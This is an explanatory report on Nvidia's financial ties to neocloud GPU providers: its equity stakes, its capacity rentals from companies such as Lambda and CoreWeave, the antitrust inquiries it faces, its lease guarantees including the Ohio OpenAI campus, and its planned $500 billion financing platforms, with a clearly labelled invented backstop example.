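Nvidia owns shares in both CoreWeave and Lambda, but CoreWeave was first with each of the last few GPU generations. This suggests that a stake alone doesn't give a neocloud priority, and that size and readiness matter a lot.

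Data center readiness limits how many GPUs clouds can deploy. CoreWeave pulled out of a planned Texas data center after the developer, Poolside, failed to get the first GPUs running by the deadline. By December 2026, some investors worried that Nvidia would soon make more chips than data centers could install.

Nvidia might also prefer good operators because new generations of hardware often have faults, which a skilled team will find sooner. Nanos and colleagues estimated that, for large training jobs, a cluster from one of the better clouds costs the user 5% to 15% less overall than one from a weaker cloud at the same price per GPU. For simple inference jobs, there was almost no difference. If quality were Nvidia's reason, the best-run clouds should get priority whether or not Nvidia owns part of them.

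These explanations are hard to separate. Nvidia's money helps some neoclouds lease buildings and secure power, so a company may be ready first because Nvidia favored it earlier. A neocloud has technical reasons to follow Nvidia's design, since racks need the right cooling and wiring, but Nvidia also earns more revenue if the neocloud buys its network equipment. If that purchase moved the neocloud up the queue, competition lawyers would call it tying, which means making access to one product depend on buying another.

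The best test would compare neoclouds that placed similar orders at about the same time and had power ready on the same date, but differed in whether they also bought AMD chips. If the AMD buyers regularly waited longer, Nvidia would probably be favoring loyal customers. It would also help to know whether any neocloud's deliveries slipped soon after it announced a deal with an Nvidia rival. Nvidia and the server makers have the records needed to check this, and a competition authority can demand them.

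It seems likely from public evidence that Nvidia wants neoclouds to grow and allocates chips with that in mind. The claim that it punishes disloyal customers is unproven.

### Competition inquiries

In its annual report of February 2024, Nvidia disclosed that regulators in the European Union, Britain and China had asked for information about its GPU sales and its efforts to allocate supply. By the end of 2025, none of them had publicly found that Nvidia allocated chips unfairly.

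France's competition authority had begun earlier, raiding a company in the graphics card business in September 2023. Nvidia later confirmed that the authority had collected information from it. In June 2024 the authority published an opinion on competition in generative AI, warning that chip suppliers might fix prices, restrict supply, impose unfair contract terms or discriminate among customers. It was also concerned about the industry's dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and about Nvidia's investments in AI clouds such as CoreWeave.

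An opinion of this kind is advice about a market, not a ruling that anyone broke the law. Days later Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the authority was preparing formal charges against Nvidia, which declined to comment. The authority had announced no charges by the end of 2025.

In mid-2024, the US Justice Department took responsibility for examining Nvidia under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, according to reports citing unnamed sources. That September, Bloomberg reported that the department had sent subpoenas. Bloomberg's sources said officials were asking whether Nvidia made it hard for customers to switch suppliers, and whether it gave better supply and prices to customers who used only its technology or bought its complete systems.

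Nvidia replied that it had checked with the department and had not received a subpoena. It said it "wins on merit" and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. The department had brought no case by the end of 2025. Authorities often drop inquiries without announcing it, so it is unclear whether the French and American ones are still open in late 2026.

The European Commission unconditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai in December 2024. Reuters reported that month that the Commission was separately asking Nvidia's competitors and customers whether the company bundled GPUs with network equipment. Those questions did not amount to a formal investigation.

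China went furthest. When it approved Nvidia's purchase of the network equipment maker Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and not to force them to buy products together. In September 2025 its market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese antitrust law and the conditions of that approval, without specifying how. Nvidia said it complied with the law in all respects. The finding came during a trade dispute in which American export controls were limiting what Nvidia could sell in China. That November the White House said China had agreed to end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies.

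## What does Nvidia own in the neoclouds, and what does it rent back from them?

Nvidia's investments in AI clouds have grown a lot since 2024, when the French competition authority raised concerns about them, but they are still a small part of what the company owns. By July 2026, Nvidia had invested, or agreed to invest, more than $7 billion directly in AI cloud companies, according to an analysis by The Information cited in *Huang* (Dina, 2026).

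Dina also mentions $99 billion in shares of companies that buy Nvidia's chips, but that figure seems to be Nvidia's entire portfolio. In its report for the quarter to July 26, Nvidia (2026) listed $47.7 billion of holdings in public companies, $47.9 billion in private ones and $3.3 billion in firms that finance data centers, which add up to $98.9 billion. The total probably includes stakes in the chipmaker Intel, in which Nvidia invested $5 billion in 2025, and in AI developers such as OpenAI.

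For the neoclouds, though, $7 billion is a lot. Venture capital investors put $6.6 billion into them in 2026 up to late October, more than in any previous full year, according to *Neoclouds Secure Record Funds as Nvidia's Huang Says More Investment Is Required* (Robbins, 2026).

### The stakes

Nvidia does not publish a full list of its stakes. The table draws on company announcements, securities filings and press reports.

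| Company | Nvidia's investment | Form | Share held | Board seat or veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $100 million in 2023, $250 million at its March 2025 stock market listing, $2 billion in January 2026 | Class A shares | About 47 million shares, roughly 9% (January 2026) | None announced |
| Nebius | About $25 million in December 2024, $2 billion in March 2026 | Shares, then a pre-funded warrant | 9.3% (July 2026) | None announced |
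| Nscale | £500 million, announced September 2025 | Shares, and rights to later shares | Not public | Not public |
| Crusoe | Part of a $600 million round in December 2024 and a $1.38 billion round in October 2025 | Shares | Not public | Not public |
| Lambda | Part of a $480 million round in February 2025 | Shares | Not public | Not public |
| Firmus | Part of an A$330 million round in September 2025 | Shares | Not public | Not public |
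| Together AI | An investor as of October 2026, amount not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The totals for Crusoe, Lambda and Firmus cover all the investors in each round, so Nvidia's part could be small. In October 2026 Nvidia was discussing a further investment of hundreds of millions of dollars in Firmus, an Australian company that had just abandoned its stock market listing.

Nvidia gets some stakes without paying cash. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the quarter to April 26, describes agreements in which Nvidia guaranteed partners' leases in return for warrants. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a set price, so it gains value if the share price rises. In the next quarter, Nvidia received warrants covering $4.8 billion of shares in listed companies and valued the warrants at $824 million. It did not name the companies, and some may be suppliers rather than neoclouds.

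### Nebius and the 9.3%

Nvidia first invested in Nebius in December 2024, when it bought about 1.19 million shares at $21 each. In March 2026 it paid $2 billion for a pre-funded warrant, which lets it collect about 21.1 million more shares for almost no further payment. In July it disclosed a 9.3% stake.

The two purchases total about 22.3 million shares. That is 9.3% of 239 million, which is close to Nebius's Class A share count with the warrant shares included. So the disclosure probably counts shares that Nvidia had paid for but not yet received.

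US securities rules require this way of counting. An investor that holds more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must disclose the holding, which includes any shares the investor has a right to acquire within 60 days. Shares under a warrant that cannot be exercised for six months are therefore not counted for the first four months. This 60-day rule may explain why an investment made in March appeared in a disclosure in July.

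Nvidia reported its Nebius stake as passive, certifying that it does not hold the shares to change or influence control of the company. An investor that wants to replace directors or push for a merger has to file a longer form and explain its plans. A passive investor can still vote its shares and do other business with the company, and Nvidia supplies the chips that Nebius depends on.

The 9.3% figure also overstates Nvidia's voting power. Nebius has Class B shares with ten votes each, and the warrant shares carry no votes until Nvidia exercises the warrants.

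### What Nvidia rents

Nvidia reports the total it has promised to pay for capacity purchases, which are multi-year contracts to rent computing power from cloud companies. The figures below are the future payments outstanding on each date, not its annual spending.

| Date | Cloud service commitments |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | $3.5 billion |
| January 2025 | $10.9 billion |
| October 2025 | $26 billion |
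| April 2026 | $30 billion |
| July 2026 | $29 billion, plus $36 billion of "AI cloud agreements" |

The total tripled in fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, and had nearly tripled again by April 2026. It then stopped growing, but a new category appeared beside it in the July report.

The $29 billion is for Nvidia's own use. Nvidia reported that the contracts support research on its open AI models, including the Nemotron language models and GR00T robotics models, and on its software for self-driving vehicles. Earlier filings had also mentioned DGX Cloud, which served outside customers. The research explanation is believable because only about $8 billion of the total falls due in the fiscal year that starts in February 2027, and Nvidia was already spending $6.3 billion a quarter on research and development in early 2026.

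The other $36 billion covers agreements in which a cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment and Nvidia commits to renting capacity from it. These agreements work somewhat like insurance against empty data centers. The cloud company can stop supplying Nvidia whenever it likes and sell the capacity to someone else at a better price, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers, or Nvidia itself, use the machines. If demand stays strong, Nvidia may end up renting very little of this capacity, so adding the two totals to get $65 billion would exaggerate how much it plans to use.

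Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Supply commitments made up $390 billion of that. The remaining $150 billion is only slightly more than July's equivalent of $143 billion, which suggests that the cloud commitments did not jump again in the autumn, though they could have grown while other commitments shrank.

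Nvidia does not disclose how much of the $29 billion goes to neoclouds. Amazon, Google, Oracle and Microsoft hosted DGX Cloud early on, so hyperscalers may well receive a good part of it. Measured AI estimates that neoclouds were earning $12 billion a quarter in mid-2026. Even if they received the whole $8 billion due next fiscal year, it would equal only about a sixth of that revenue, annualized. But Nvidia can be a small neocloud's most important customer.

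### The Lambda rental

The best-known example of a capacity purchase is one that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly backs away from its effort* describes as 18,000 GPUs for $1.5 billion over four years. Four years contain 35,040 hours, so the price works out as:

$1.5 billion ÷ (18,000 × 35,040) = $2.38 per GPU-hour

That is 22% above the $1.95 midpoint of SemiAnalysis's H100 index for April to June 2025. The calculation behind this apparently modest premium merges two separate deals.

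The Information first reported the arrangement in September 2025 and identified the neocloud as Lambda. According to its report, Nvidia agreed to pay $1.3 billion over four years for 10,000 GPUs and $200 million for 8,000 more over an unspecified period. The first deal comes to $3.71 per GPU-hour. If the second also lasted four years, its price would be only $0.71, far below the market, so a shorter contract is more likely. At $1.95 an hour, $200 million would pay for 8,000 GPUs for about a year and a half.

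The 10,000 figure almost certainly refers to GPUs, though some coverage said "GPU servers." With eight GPUs in each server, the price would fall to $0.46 per GPU-hour, which no neocloud could afford to accept.

Whether Nvidia overpaid depends on which chips it rented. For H100s, $3.71 per GPU-hour would be nearly twice the market rate, and a four-year customer would normally expect a discount. For newer Blackwell chips the price looks ordinary, since neoclouds' five-year deals in 2026 come to roughly $2.30 to $4.50. The price alone doesn't show that Nvidia was subsidizing Lambda.

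The deal mattered to Lambda because it made Nvidia its largest customer as Lambda was preparing to go public, and because a four-year contract with one of the world's richest companies is good security for a loan. If the 18,000 GPUs were GB300s, they would need about 37 megawatts, more than a third of the capacity Lambda had running in early 2026. Older chips would need less.

### Is Nvidia paying for its own sales?

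Critics of circular financing argue that Nvidia gives its customers money that they use to buy its chips, so its sales overstate real demand. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) mentions criticism of Nvidia's investments in OpenAI and CoreWeave. Similarly, in the late 1990s, telephone equipment makers such as Lucent lent money to young companies that bought their equipment, and lost heavily when many of those companies failed.

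In January 2026 Nvidia bought $2 billion of CoreWeave shares. CoreWeave could use that cash, and the extra borrowing it made possible, to order servers from a company such as Dell, which then buys GPUs from Nvidia. Nvidia records the GPU sale as revenue immediately. If it later rents some of the same machines, the rent helps CoreWeave repay its lenders, and Nvidia recognizes that expense over several years.

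Borrowing makes the effect larger. Suppose, for illustration, that a neocloud borrows $3 for every $1 Nvidia invests and spends 60% of the combined $4 on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia would receive $2.40 in orders for each dollar it invested. Its gross margin is about 75%, so it would keep around $1.80 after the cost of making the products, and it would still own the shares.

This arithmetic assumes that nobody else would have bought the chips. That was probably false for most of 2026, because Nvidia could have sold the GPUs to other waiting customers. During a shortage, investing in a neocloud mostly changes who gets the chips, which Dylan Patel argued is what Nvidia wants. The investments would do more to raise total sales if supply caught up with demand. But that is also when the neoclouds would be most likely to fail and Nvidia's shares in them to lose their value.

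Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in August 2026 that the returns "will be excellent, and our risk is limited" (Fortune, 2026). She also called Nvidia's platform "fungible and durable", meaning that other customers could use the equipment if a partner's plans changed. In a November 2025 memo to analysts, Nvidia argued that the companies it invests in get most of their revenue from customers other than Nvidia.

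Nvidia's argument about outside customers is convincing for CoreWeave. Meta's contract alone is worth $21 billion, nine times what Nvidia is known to have invested in CoreWeave, and Meta earns its money from advertising. The argument is weaker for Lambda, because Nvidia was its supplier, a shareholder and its largest customer. But even if all $1.5 billion of the Lambda deals fell in a single year, they would equal only 0.4% of Nvidia's revenue of $362 billion in the four quarters to October 2026.

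The neocloud investments are also small beside that revenue:

| Nvidia's money | Amount | Compared with four quarters' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Direct investments in AI clouds, made or agreed by July 2026 | Over $7 billion | About 2% |
| Cloud service payments due in the fiscal year from February 2027 | $8 billion | About 2% |
| Orders that $7 billion would produce in the borrowing example above | About $17 billion | About 5% |

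Nvidia made the investments over more than three years, so they would equal a smaller share of its sales in any one year. Its guarantees of other companies' obligations are much larger, but Nvidia pays only if those companies fail to meet them.

Bloomberg's figure of more than $70 billion for Nvidia's spending on the shares of partners and customers in fiscal 2026 may be too high. It appears to include $40.6 billion of "marketable securities", a term that covers bonds as well as shares. At the end of the year Nvidia held $39 billion of marketable debt, such as US Treasury bonds, and only $17.7 billion of shares in listed companies.

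Nvidia's customers are also taking longer to pay. Tunguz found that the average wait rose from 45 days to 60 in one quarter, after barely moving for two years, and sees this as a sign that Nvidia is financing weaker buyers. Kress attributed the change to longer payment terms for certain investment-grade customers, which rating agencies consider safe borrowers. Nvidia's July report describes terms of 90 days to a year for such customers. If that explains the increase, little of the extra credit went to neoclouds, since few of them have ratings that high.

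The circular financing argument is much stronger for AI developers than for neoclouds. In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia added $31 billion of shares in private companies, equal to 17% of its revenue in that period. Neoclouds can account for only a small part of that, because Nvidia's direct investments in them since 2023 total little more than $7 billion. Nvidia had committed another $25 billion to equity investments, and it described the recipients as AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies.

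Some of this money may still reach Nvidia through the neoclouds. OpenAI, for example, signed contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with CoreWeave in 2025. OpenAI could use Nvidia's investment to pay CoreWeave for computing, CoreWeave could use that payment to buy servers from Dell, and Dell could then order more chips from Nvidia. An estimate that counts only Nvidia's direct investments in neoclouds would miss this money. However, nobody outside the companies can trace individual dollars, and OpenAI also gets money from customers and other investors.

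### What control does a minority stake give?

A shareholder with 9% of a company can vote on its directors and on major decisions such as a merger, but cannot win a vote alone. Nvidia's share of the votes at CoreWeave is smaller than its share of the company, because the founders hold Class B shares with ten votes each.

Owning shares also doesn't give Nvidia the right to inspect a neocloud's customer records or order it to stop serving a customer. Directors can see much more of a company's business than ordinary shareholders can, but neither CoreWeave nor Nebius has announced a board seat for Nvidia. Investors in private companies often negotiate stronger rights, such as regular financial reports or a veto over a sale of the business. Nvidia may have such rights at Crusoe, Lambda or Nscale, but they would usually protect its investment, not give it a say in who rents the GPUs.

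Accounting rules generally require an investor to account for its stake in a company under the equity method if it has "significant influence" over that company, which the rules presume when it holds at least 20% of the votes. Nvidia's July report mentions the equity method only for its investments in infrastructure financiers, which suggests that Nvidia does not consider itself to have that much influence over CoreWeave or Nebius.

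Nvidia often can't sell its holdings in public companies quickly, which makes it harder to influence them by threatening to sell, as large shareholders sometimes do. In July 2026, $36.9 billion of its $47.7 billion in public company holdings was under short-term sale restrictions. Nvidia did not say which companies these restrictions covered.

Nvidia probably gains more practical influence over neoclouds by renting their capacity than by owning their shares. A neocloud that relies on Nvidia's rent to repay its loans has a strong reason to keep Nvidia happy, especially when the contract comes up for renewal. Nvidia may also be able to act before renewal, since it states in its April filing that cloud capacity "may be reduced or terminated", without detailing when or at what cost. The newer AI cloud agreements give the neocloud more freedom because it can sell the capacity to someone else when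 the market is good, but it still needs Nvidia's money when the market is bad.

Nvidia's stakes in the neoclouds could also make it less willing to police them. If it forced a neocloud it partly owns to drop a large customer, it could lose chip sales and its stake could fall in value. Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion of gains on all its shareholdings in the six months to July 2026, about a sixth of its pretax profit.

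## What do Nvidia's guarantees and financing deals give it?

Nvidia's largest promises to the companies that house and rent out its chips require no money up front. In these arrangements, called backstops, Nvidia agrees to pay if a neocloud can't sell its capacity or can't meet an obligation such as a lease. A backstop may never cost Nvidia anything, but it helps a neocloud get loans that lenders would otherwise refuse or make much more expensive.

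### Why neoclouds pay more to borrow

A hyperscaler can repay its loans from advertising, software or online shopping even if its GPUs sit idle, while a neocloud has little income except rent from GPUs. In May 2025 CoreWeave sold five-year bonds that pay 9.25% a year, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, sold five-year bonds at 4%. On the $2 billion that CoreWeave raised, the difference is $105 million a year in interest.

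A lender can seize the GPUs if a neocloud stops paying, but they may not be worth much by then. The midpoint of SemiAnalysis's rental price for an H100 fell 44% between the first half of 2023 and October 2025, before the shortage pushed it up again. Neoclouds are most likely to default when rental prices are low, which is also when seized GPUs sell for the least.

For this reason lenders often want to see a signed customer before they pay for the hardware. If Meta has promised to pay for five years whether or not it uses the machines, the lender is relying mainly on Meta. CoreWeave's first large GPU-backed loan, from 2023, carried interest 9.62 percentage points above a benchmark rate, according to its 2025 prospectus. In July 2025 CoreWeave announced a loan at 4 points above the benchmark, to buy equipment for a contract with OpenAI. The company had also grown and gone public in the meantime,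 so the contract doesn't explain the whole drop in the rate.

Many of a neocloud's potential customers can't give lenders this reassurance. A startup that needs 200 GPUs for three months won't sign a five-year contract, and a bank would give the contract little weight if it did. In its report for the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia describes AI clouds and AI model makers as having plenty of demand but lacking long-term contracts and investment-grade credit. Nvidia expects the big cloud companies to keep finding their own sites and power.

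Nvidia borrows easily. It sold $25 billion of bonds in June 2026, and the average discount rate on its leases, a rough guide to its borrowing costs, was 4.69% in July. A backstop gives a neocloud some of the benefit of Nvidia's credit standing.

### Promises to buy unsold capacity

In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed an agreement with Nvidia initially worth $6.3 billion. Until April 13, 2032, Nvidia has to buy any capacity in CoreWeave's data centers that CoreWeave's own customers don't use. This obligation applies even if CoreWeave hasn't missed a loan payment.

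Spread evenly over the term, $6.3 billion is about $960 million a year. CoreWeave's revenue was $2.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so the agreement would cover roughly 11% of its annual revenue at that pace. That would help in a mild slump but not save the company in a severe one. Nvidia has probably bought little under the agreement so far, since CoreWeave described its 2026 capacity as largely sold out.

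Nvidia made similar promises to other companies in the quarter to July 2026, through the $36 billion of AI cloud agreements, which typically last six years. Nvidia's possible payments start at $6 billion in the fiscal year that begins in early 2027 and peak at $8 billion the year after.

The agreements can also give Nvidia a revenue share, which is a right to part of a facility's income above an agreed threshold. Some deals combine this with Nvidia's purchase of part of the facility's capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia's Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing* (2026). Nvidia has not published the thresholds or its percentage.

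So the neocloud gives up some income in good years for protection in bad ones. Nvidia warns investors that it might not be able to use or resell all the capacity it has to buy, and that its revenue share will shrink if demand or prices fall. Nvidia would probably face both problems at the same time.

### Promises to pay the rent

A neocloud's landlord may have borrowed heavily to put up the building and connect it to power, and needs a tenant who will still be paying in 10 or 15 years. Many neoclouds are younger than that, so Nvidia guarantees some of their leases. If the tenant defaults, Nvidia covers the rent up to a limit. Nvidia calls these "land, power, and shell" guarantees, where the shell is the building without its computers. In July, the combined limit on its guarantees for AI clouds was $3.5 billion.

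Nvidia has also signed leases itself, committing $20 billion to data centers that it expects to hand over to other companies. The leases run about 15 years and start between early 2027 and early 2029. If nobody takes over a lease, Nvidia owes the rent. But Nvidia can choose which company gets a building with power, which many neoclouds would value almost as much as an early delivery of chips.

Nvidia's largest guarantee by far is for OpenAI rather than a neocloud. In August 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced that it would back OpenAI's leases at PORTS-Pike, a planned campus in Ohio, and invest $1.5 billion in the developer, SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Rooprai and Bautzer, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*). The guarantee is limited to $105 billion and covers 4.25 gigawatts of computing, enough to run about 2 million of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. Nvidia also has an option to support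 about 3.8 gigawatts more, which would add roughly $94 billion to the limit at the same rate per gigawatt.

Nvidia filed a partly redacted form of the contract with its July report. If OpenAI gets into trouble after the lease begins, the contract works like this:

1. The landlord tells Nvidia about any default. Nvidia may fix the problem on OpenAI's behalf, but doesn't have to.
2. If the tenant becomes insolvent, or still hasn't paid and the landlord intends to end the lease, Nvidia gets time to check the facts.
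3. Nvidia then chooses what to do. It can take over the lease or name another company to do so, have the landlord look for a new tenant, have the site put up for sale, or let the lease end. It can also delay the choice for up to a year while paying certain costs.
4. If Nvidia doesn't take over the lease, it pays the landlord's remaining loss, up to the limit. The State of AI, a website about the industry, describes this loss as the gap between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever a new lease or sale brings in.

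The landlord also has to pursue OpenAI and any insurance while it pursues Nvidia, and OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia for certain losses.

In return, the site must use Nvidia's reference architecture exclusively for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes the plan as securing land, power and buildings "exclusively for NVIDIA AI factories". The clause covers only this campus, and OpenAI has also agreed to buy AMD chips for use elsewhere. But sites with gigawatts of power are rare, and a rival chipmaker can't sell chips for this one even if it has a much better product in 2035.

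### An invented example

Suppose a neocloud opens a facility with about 11,400 GPUs and can rent them all out at $3 an hour each, which brings in $300 million a year. Power, staff and the building cost $80 million a year, however many GPUs are in use. The company has borrowed $600 million for five years at 8%, so it pays its lenders about $150 million a year.

Nvidia agrees to buy any unsold capacity at 80% of the normal price. In return, it gets 20% of any revenue above $250 million that the facility earns from other customers. All of these numbers are made up, and the table is in millions of dollars a year.

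| Capacity sold to customers | Customer revenue | Left after costs and debt, no backstop | Nvidia pays | Nvidia's revenue share | Left after costs and debt, with backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 70 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Half | 150 | −80 | 120 | 0 | 40 |
| None | 0 | −230 | 240 | 0 | 10 |

If the neocloud sells only half its capacity, it can't pay its lenders without the backstop. The backstop lets it pay them even if it has no customers, provided Nvidia keeps its promise. A lender might then accept 6% interest instead of 8%, which would save the neocloud about $8 million a year, nearly enough to cover the $10 million it gives Nvidia in a good year.

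The most Nvidia can pay in a year is $240 million, but it should expect to pay less. If the facility has an 80% chance of selling out, a 15% chance of selling half its capacity and a 5% chance of selling nothing, Nvidia would pay an average of $30 million a year. Counting its revenue share reduces that to $22 million a year, or $110 million over five years. If the neocloud spent $400 million on Nvidia products, Nvidia would have made about $300 million on them at its usual gross margin. The backstop is therefore a good deal for Nvidia if the sale would not have happened without it. Nvidia would also get the use of any capacity it paid for.

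Guaranteeing hundreds of facilities is riskier than the calculation for one suggests, because many of the guarantees could come due at once. If demand for AI computing fell sharply, many neoclouds would have empty data centers in the same year, and Nvidia would have to pay for those data centers while selling fewer chips.

### The $170 billion total

In October 2026 The Information added up Nvidia's support for neoclouds and other large customers, using company filings up to the July quarter. As Dina reports, it found as much as $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments, plus the more than $7 billion of direct investment in AI clouds. Four items in Nvidia's July report add up to exactly $164.5 billion:

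| Commitment | Maximum | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees for the Ohio campus | $105 billion | OpenAI and SB Energy |
| AI cloud agreements | $36 billion | AI clouds |
| Leases Nvidia plans to hand over | $20 billion | Unnamed companies |
| Lease guarantees for AI clouds | $3.5 billion | AI clouds |

Only $39.5 billion of this, or 24%, is clearly for neoclouds. Even if they took over every lease Nvidia has signed for others, their share would rise only to 36%. Most of the money backs a single AI developer, so headlines about $170 billion for neoclouds are misleading.

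The four items also carry different risks. Nvidia owes rent on the $20 billion of leases unless it finds someone to take them. It owes money under the AI cloud agreements if capacity goes unsold, which could happen in an ordinary downturn. It pays on the guarantees only after a tenant defaults.

Nvidia is especially far from having to pay anything under the Ohio guarantee. The campus has nine phases, and Nvidia expects the first to be ready in the fiscal year that begins in early 2028. Nvidia's exposure grows as each phase opens and shrinks as OpenAI pays rent. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a high enough credit rating.

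In November 2026 Colette Kress, then interim chief executive and finance chief, told analysts that the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computers are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). If the project stalls before then, Nvidia owes nothing under the guarantee. Kress reportedly also had the guarantee cut from $250 billion to $105 billion before it was signed.

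Nvidia had made no payments on its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Their combined limit had risen from $108.5 billion to $118 billion in about three months. OpenAI's share was still $105 billion, so the limit for other companies had nearly quadrupled, from $3.5 billion to $13 billion. EconoTimes had earlier reported that Nvidia was considering billions of dollars of credit support for a data center that Nscale planned for Anthropic, but it is unclear whether the increase includes that project.

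If the AI cloud agreements and the leases for other companies stayed at their July level of $56 billion, The Information's $164.5 billion would have grown to about $174 billion by late October. Nvidia reported earning $65.3 billion in the October quarter, so it could cover the $13 billion of guarantees outside Ohio with less than three weeks' profit.

Some larger totals in the press include very different commitments. The $530 billion in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* matches the sum of the $164.5 billion and Nvidia's $366 billion of other commitments in July. But $279 billion of that total was for supplies and manufacturing capacity, mostly memory and factories to make Nvidia's own products, rather than guarantees of anyone's debt. The $540 billion that Shilov reported for October appears to leave the guarantees out, so the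 difference between the two totals doesn't show how much Nvidia's commitments grew.

### The $500 billion financing platforms

On August 10, 2026, Nvidia announced that it aims to raise more than $500 billion of outside money over time for AI infrastructure, working with six of the world's largest investment firms and banks: Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR.

SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia taps Wall Street for a half-trillion dollars* (2026) describes Nvidia as having "struck deals" with the six firms. In its July report, Nvidia calls the documents memorandums of understanding, which record what the parties intend to do, and warns that they may not lead to final agreements. Nvidia has not publicly described any obligation for the firms to lend a particular sum to a particular company. The $500 billion is a target, so it would be a mistake to add it to the $170 billion.

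The investment firms are supposed to do the underwriting, which means deciding whether a project is safe enough to finance and on what terms. Jensen Huang said they would "independently underwrite AI infrastructure", and the July report says they will also provide the money. Nvidia may choose to offer "limited residual-value support" for part of a project. Residual value is what equipment is worth at the end of a loan or lease. If Nvidia promised, for example, that used GPUs would still be worth a certain amount, a lender would worry less about how quickly they lose value.

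It is unclear whether borrowers must buy Nvidia designs. The July report describes the money as funding for Nvidia's partners and customers but doesn't state that every project must use Nvidia chips. SiliconANGLE mentions data centers full of Nvidia GPUs and factories to make more of them. Most of the money would probably buy Nvidia equipment, since Nvidia can refuse to support the residual value of anything else. But nothing published about the platforms resembles the 20-year exclusivity clause in Ohio.

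If the platforms work as planned, they could make neoclouds less dependent on Nvidia. A neocloud that can borrow from Blackstone based on its own customers has less need for Nvidia's backstop, and Blackstone would decide whether to lend. Nvidia would still influence lending if lenders required its residual-value support before financing smaller companies. Nvidia has also talked to insurers about loans backed by its chips, according to Dina. An insurer could take on some of the risk that Nvidia now carries.

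### What happened to Firmus

Firmus, the Australian company in which Nvidia owns shares, abandoned its planned stock market listing in October 2026 after failing to attract enough global investors. It had hoped to raise up to $5.5 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion, according to reports that Dina cites.

John Pearce, the chief investment officer of a large Australian pension fund, said Firmus had a compelling story but not "a compelling valuation". He was objecting to the price, so investors might have bought the shares at a lower one. Venture capital investment in neoclouds was also at a record in 2026, so the failed listing doesn't show that outside money had dried up everywhere. Huang told CNBC that month that demand for neoclouds was "off the charts", though he has also acknowledged that they struggle to raise capital. Customers can want more GPUs than a neocloud has while investors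 doubt that its profits will justify its share price.

The further investment that Firmus was discussing with Nvidia could help it survive, but even $500 million would be only 9% of what Firmus had hoped to raise from its listing. Without other investors, a company in this position has to build less, borrow more or accept a lower valuation.

The episode also suggests that Nvidia's bargaining power is greatest over neoclouds that have commitments to meet and no other willing investor. Such a company might accept an exclusivity clause, a revenue share or closer supervision, while one that has just raised $5.5 billion can refuse terms it dislikes. The terms that Nvidia and Firmus discussed are not public, so there is no evidence that Nvidia asked for any of these concessions.

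Nvidia may also become more selective. Kress told analysts in November that the company was "taking a very strong look" at which types of companies to help finance. She had reportedly resisted some of Huang's more ambitious deals, according to Technopolis News. This caution may not last, because Huang returned as chief executive later in November.

### Powers over a borrower

Lenders and guarantors usually ask for some control over the company they support. They may forbid it from taking on more debt or require regular financial statements. The Ohio contract is the best public evidence of what Nvidia asks for, although Nvidia's terms for neoclouds could be quite different.

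In Ohio, the landlord and OpenAI's tenant company can't change the lease or the power contracts without Nvidia's written permission. But the published text doesn't require OpenAI to get Nvidia's permission to take on a customer or train a model.

Nvidia can also step in after a tenant defaults and decide who runs the site next. This is a strong power, because Nvidia could pass over a company it distrusted. But it can't use the power against a tenant that pays its rent, even one that rents GPUs to a sanctioned company.

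Nvidia also gets limited rights to information. The landlord has to report defaults, confirm that it has given Nvidia complete copies of the main contracts, and provide documents that Nvidia reasonably requests to check whether the guarantee applies. Nvidia's staff may visit, after giving notice, to inspect or remove equipment that Nvidia owns. The published text doesn't entitle them to see who is using the other computers or for what.

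Much of the contract is secret. The copy Nvidia filed leaves out the formula for the landlord's loss, most of the deadlines, the detailed rules for taking over or reletting the site, and the credit rating that would end the guarantee. It also refers to a separate letter agreement that Nvidia did not file. A confidentiality clause covers the guarantee's existence as well as its terms, except where the law requires disclosure. Nvidia may therefore have smaller guarantees that neither side has announced.

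Even less is public about the AI cloud agreements. Nvidia filed none of them with its July report and did not name the companies involved. Outsiders can't tell whether a neocloud needs Nvidia's approval to sign a large customer, or whether Nvidia can withdraw its support if that customer is breaking the law.

The agreements' terms imply that Nvidia regularly receives some information about each facility. It can't calculate a revenue share without knowing what other customers pay in total, or buy unsold capacity without knowing how much there is. It might receive only totals, though, and not customers' names. The neocloud can probably choose its customers fairly freely, because it can decide on its own to stop supplying Nvidia and sell the capacity to someone who pays more, which would be an odd right to grant if Nvidia had to approve every sale.

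Reselling capacity could give Nvidia more direct control. If a neocloud fails to find customers, Nvidia buys the computing time and may be able to rent it to someone else. Nvidia would then choose the customer and sign the contract, and it could refuse anyone who failed its checks. But this would apply only to capacity that nobody else wanted, so Nvidia would have very little to resell during a shortage.

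The agreements also change who loses money when a neocloud turns a customer away. In the invented example, a suspicious customer wants half of a facility. The other half would be rented anyway, but nobody else would rent this one. Without a backstop, refusing the customer costs the neocloud $150 million a year and leaves it unable to pay its lenders. With the backstop, refusing costs the neocloud only $20 million, because Nvidia pays $120 million for the empty half and loses its $10 million revenue share.

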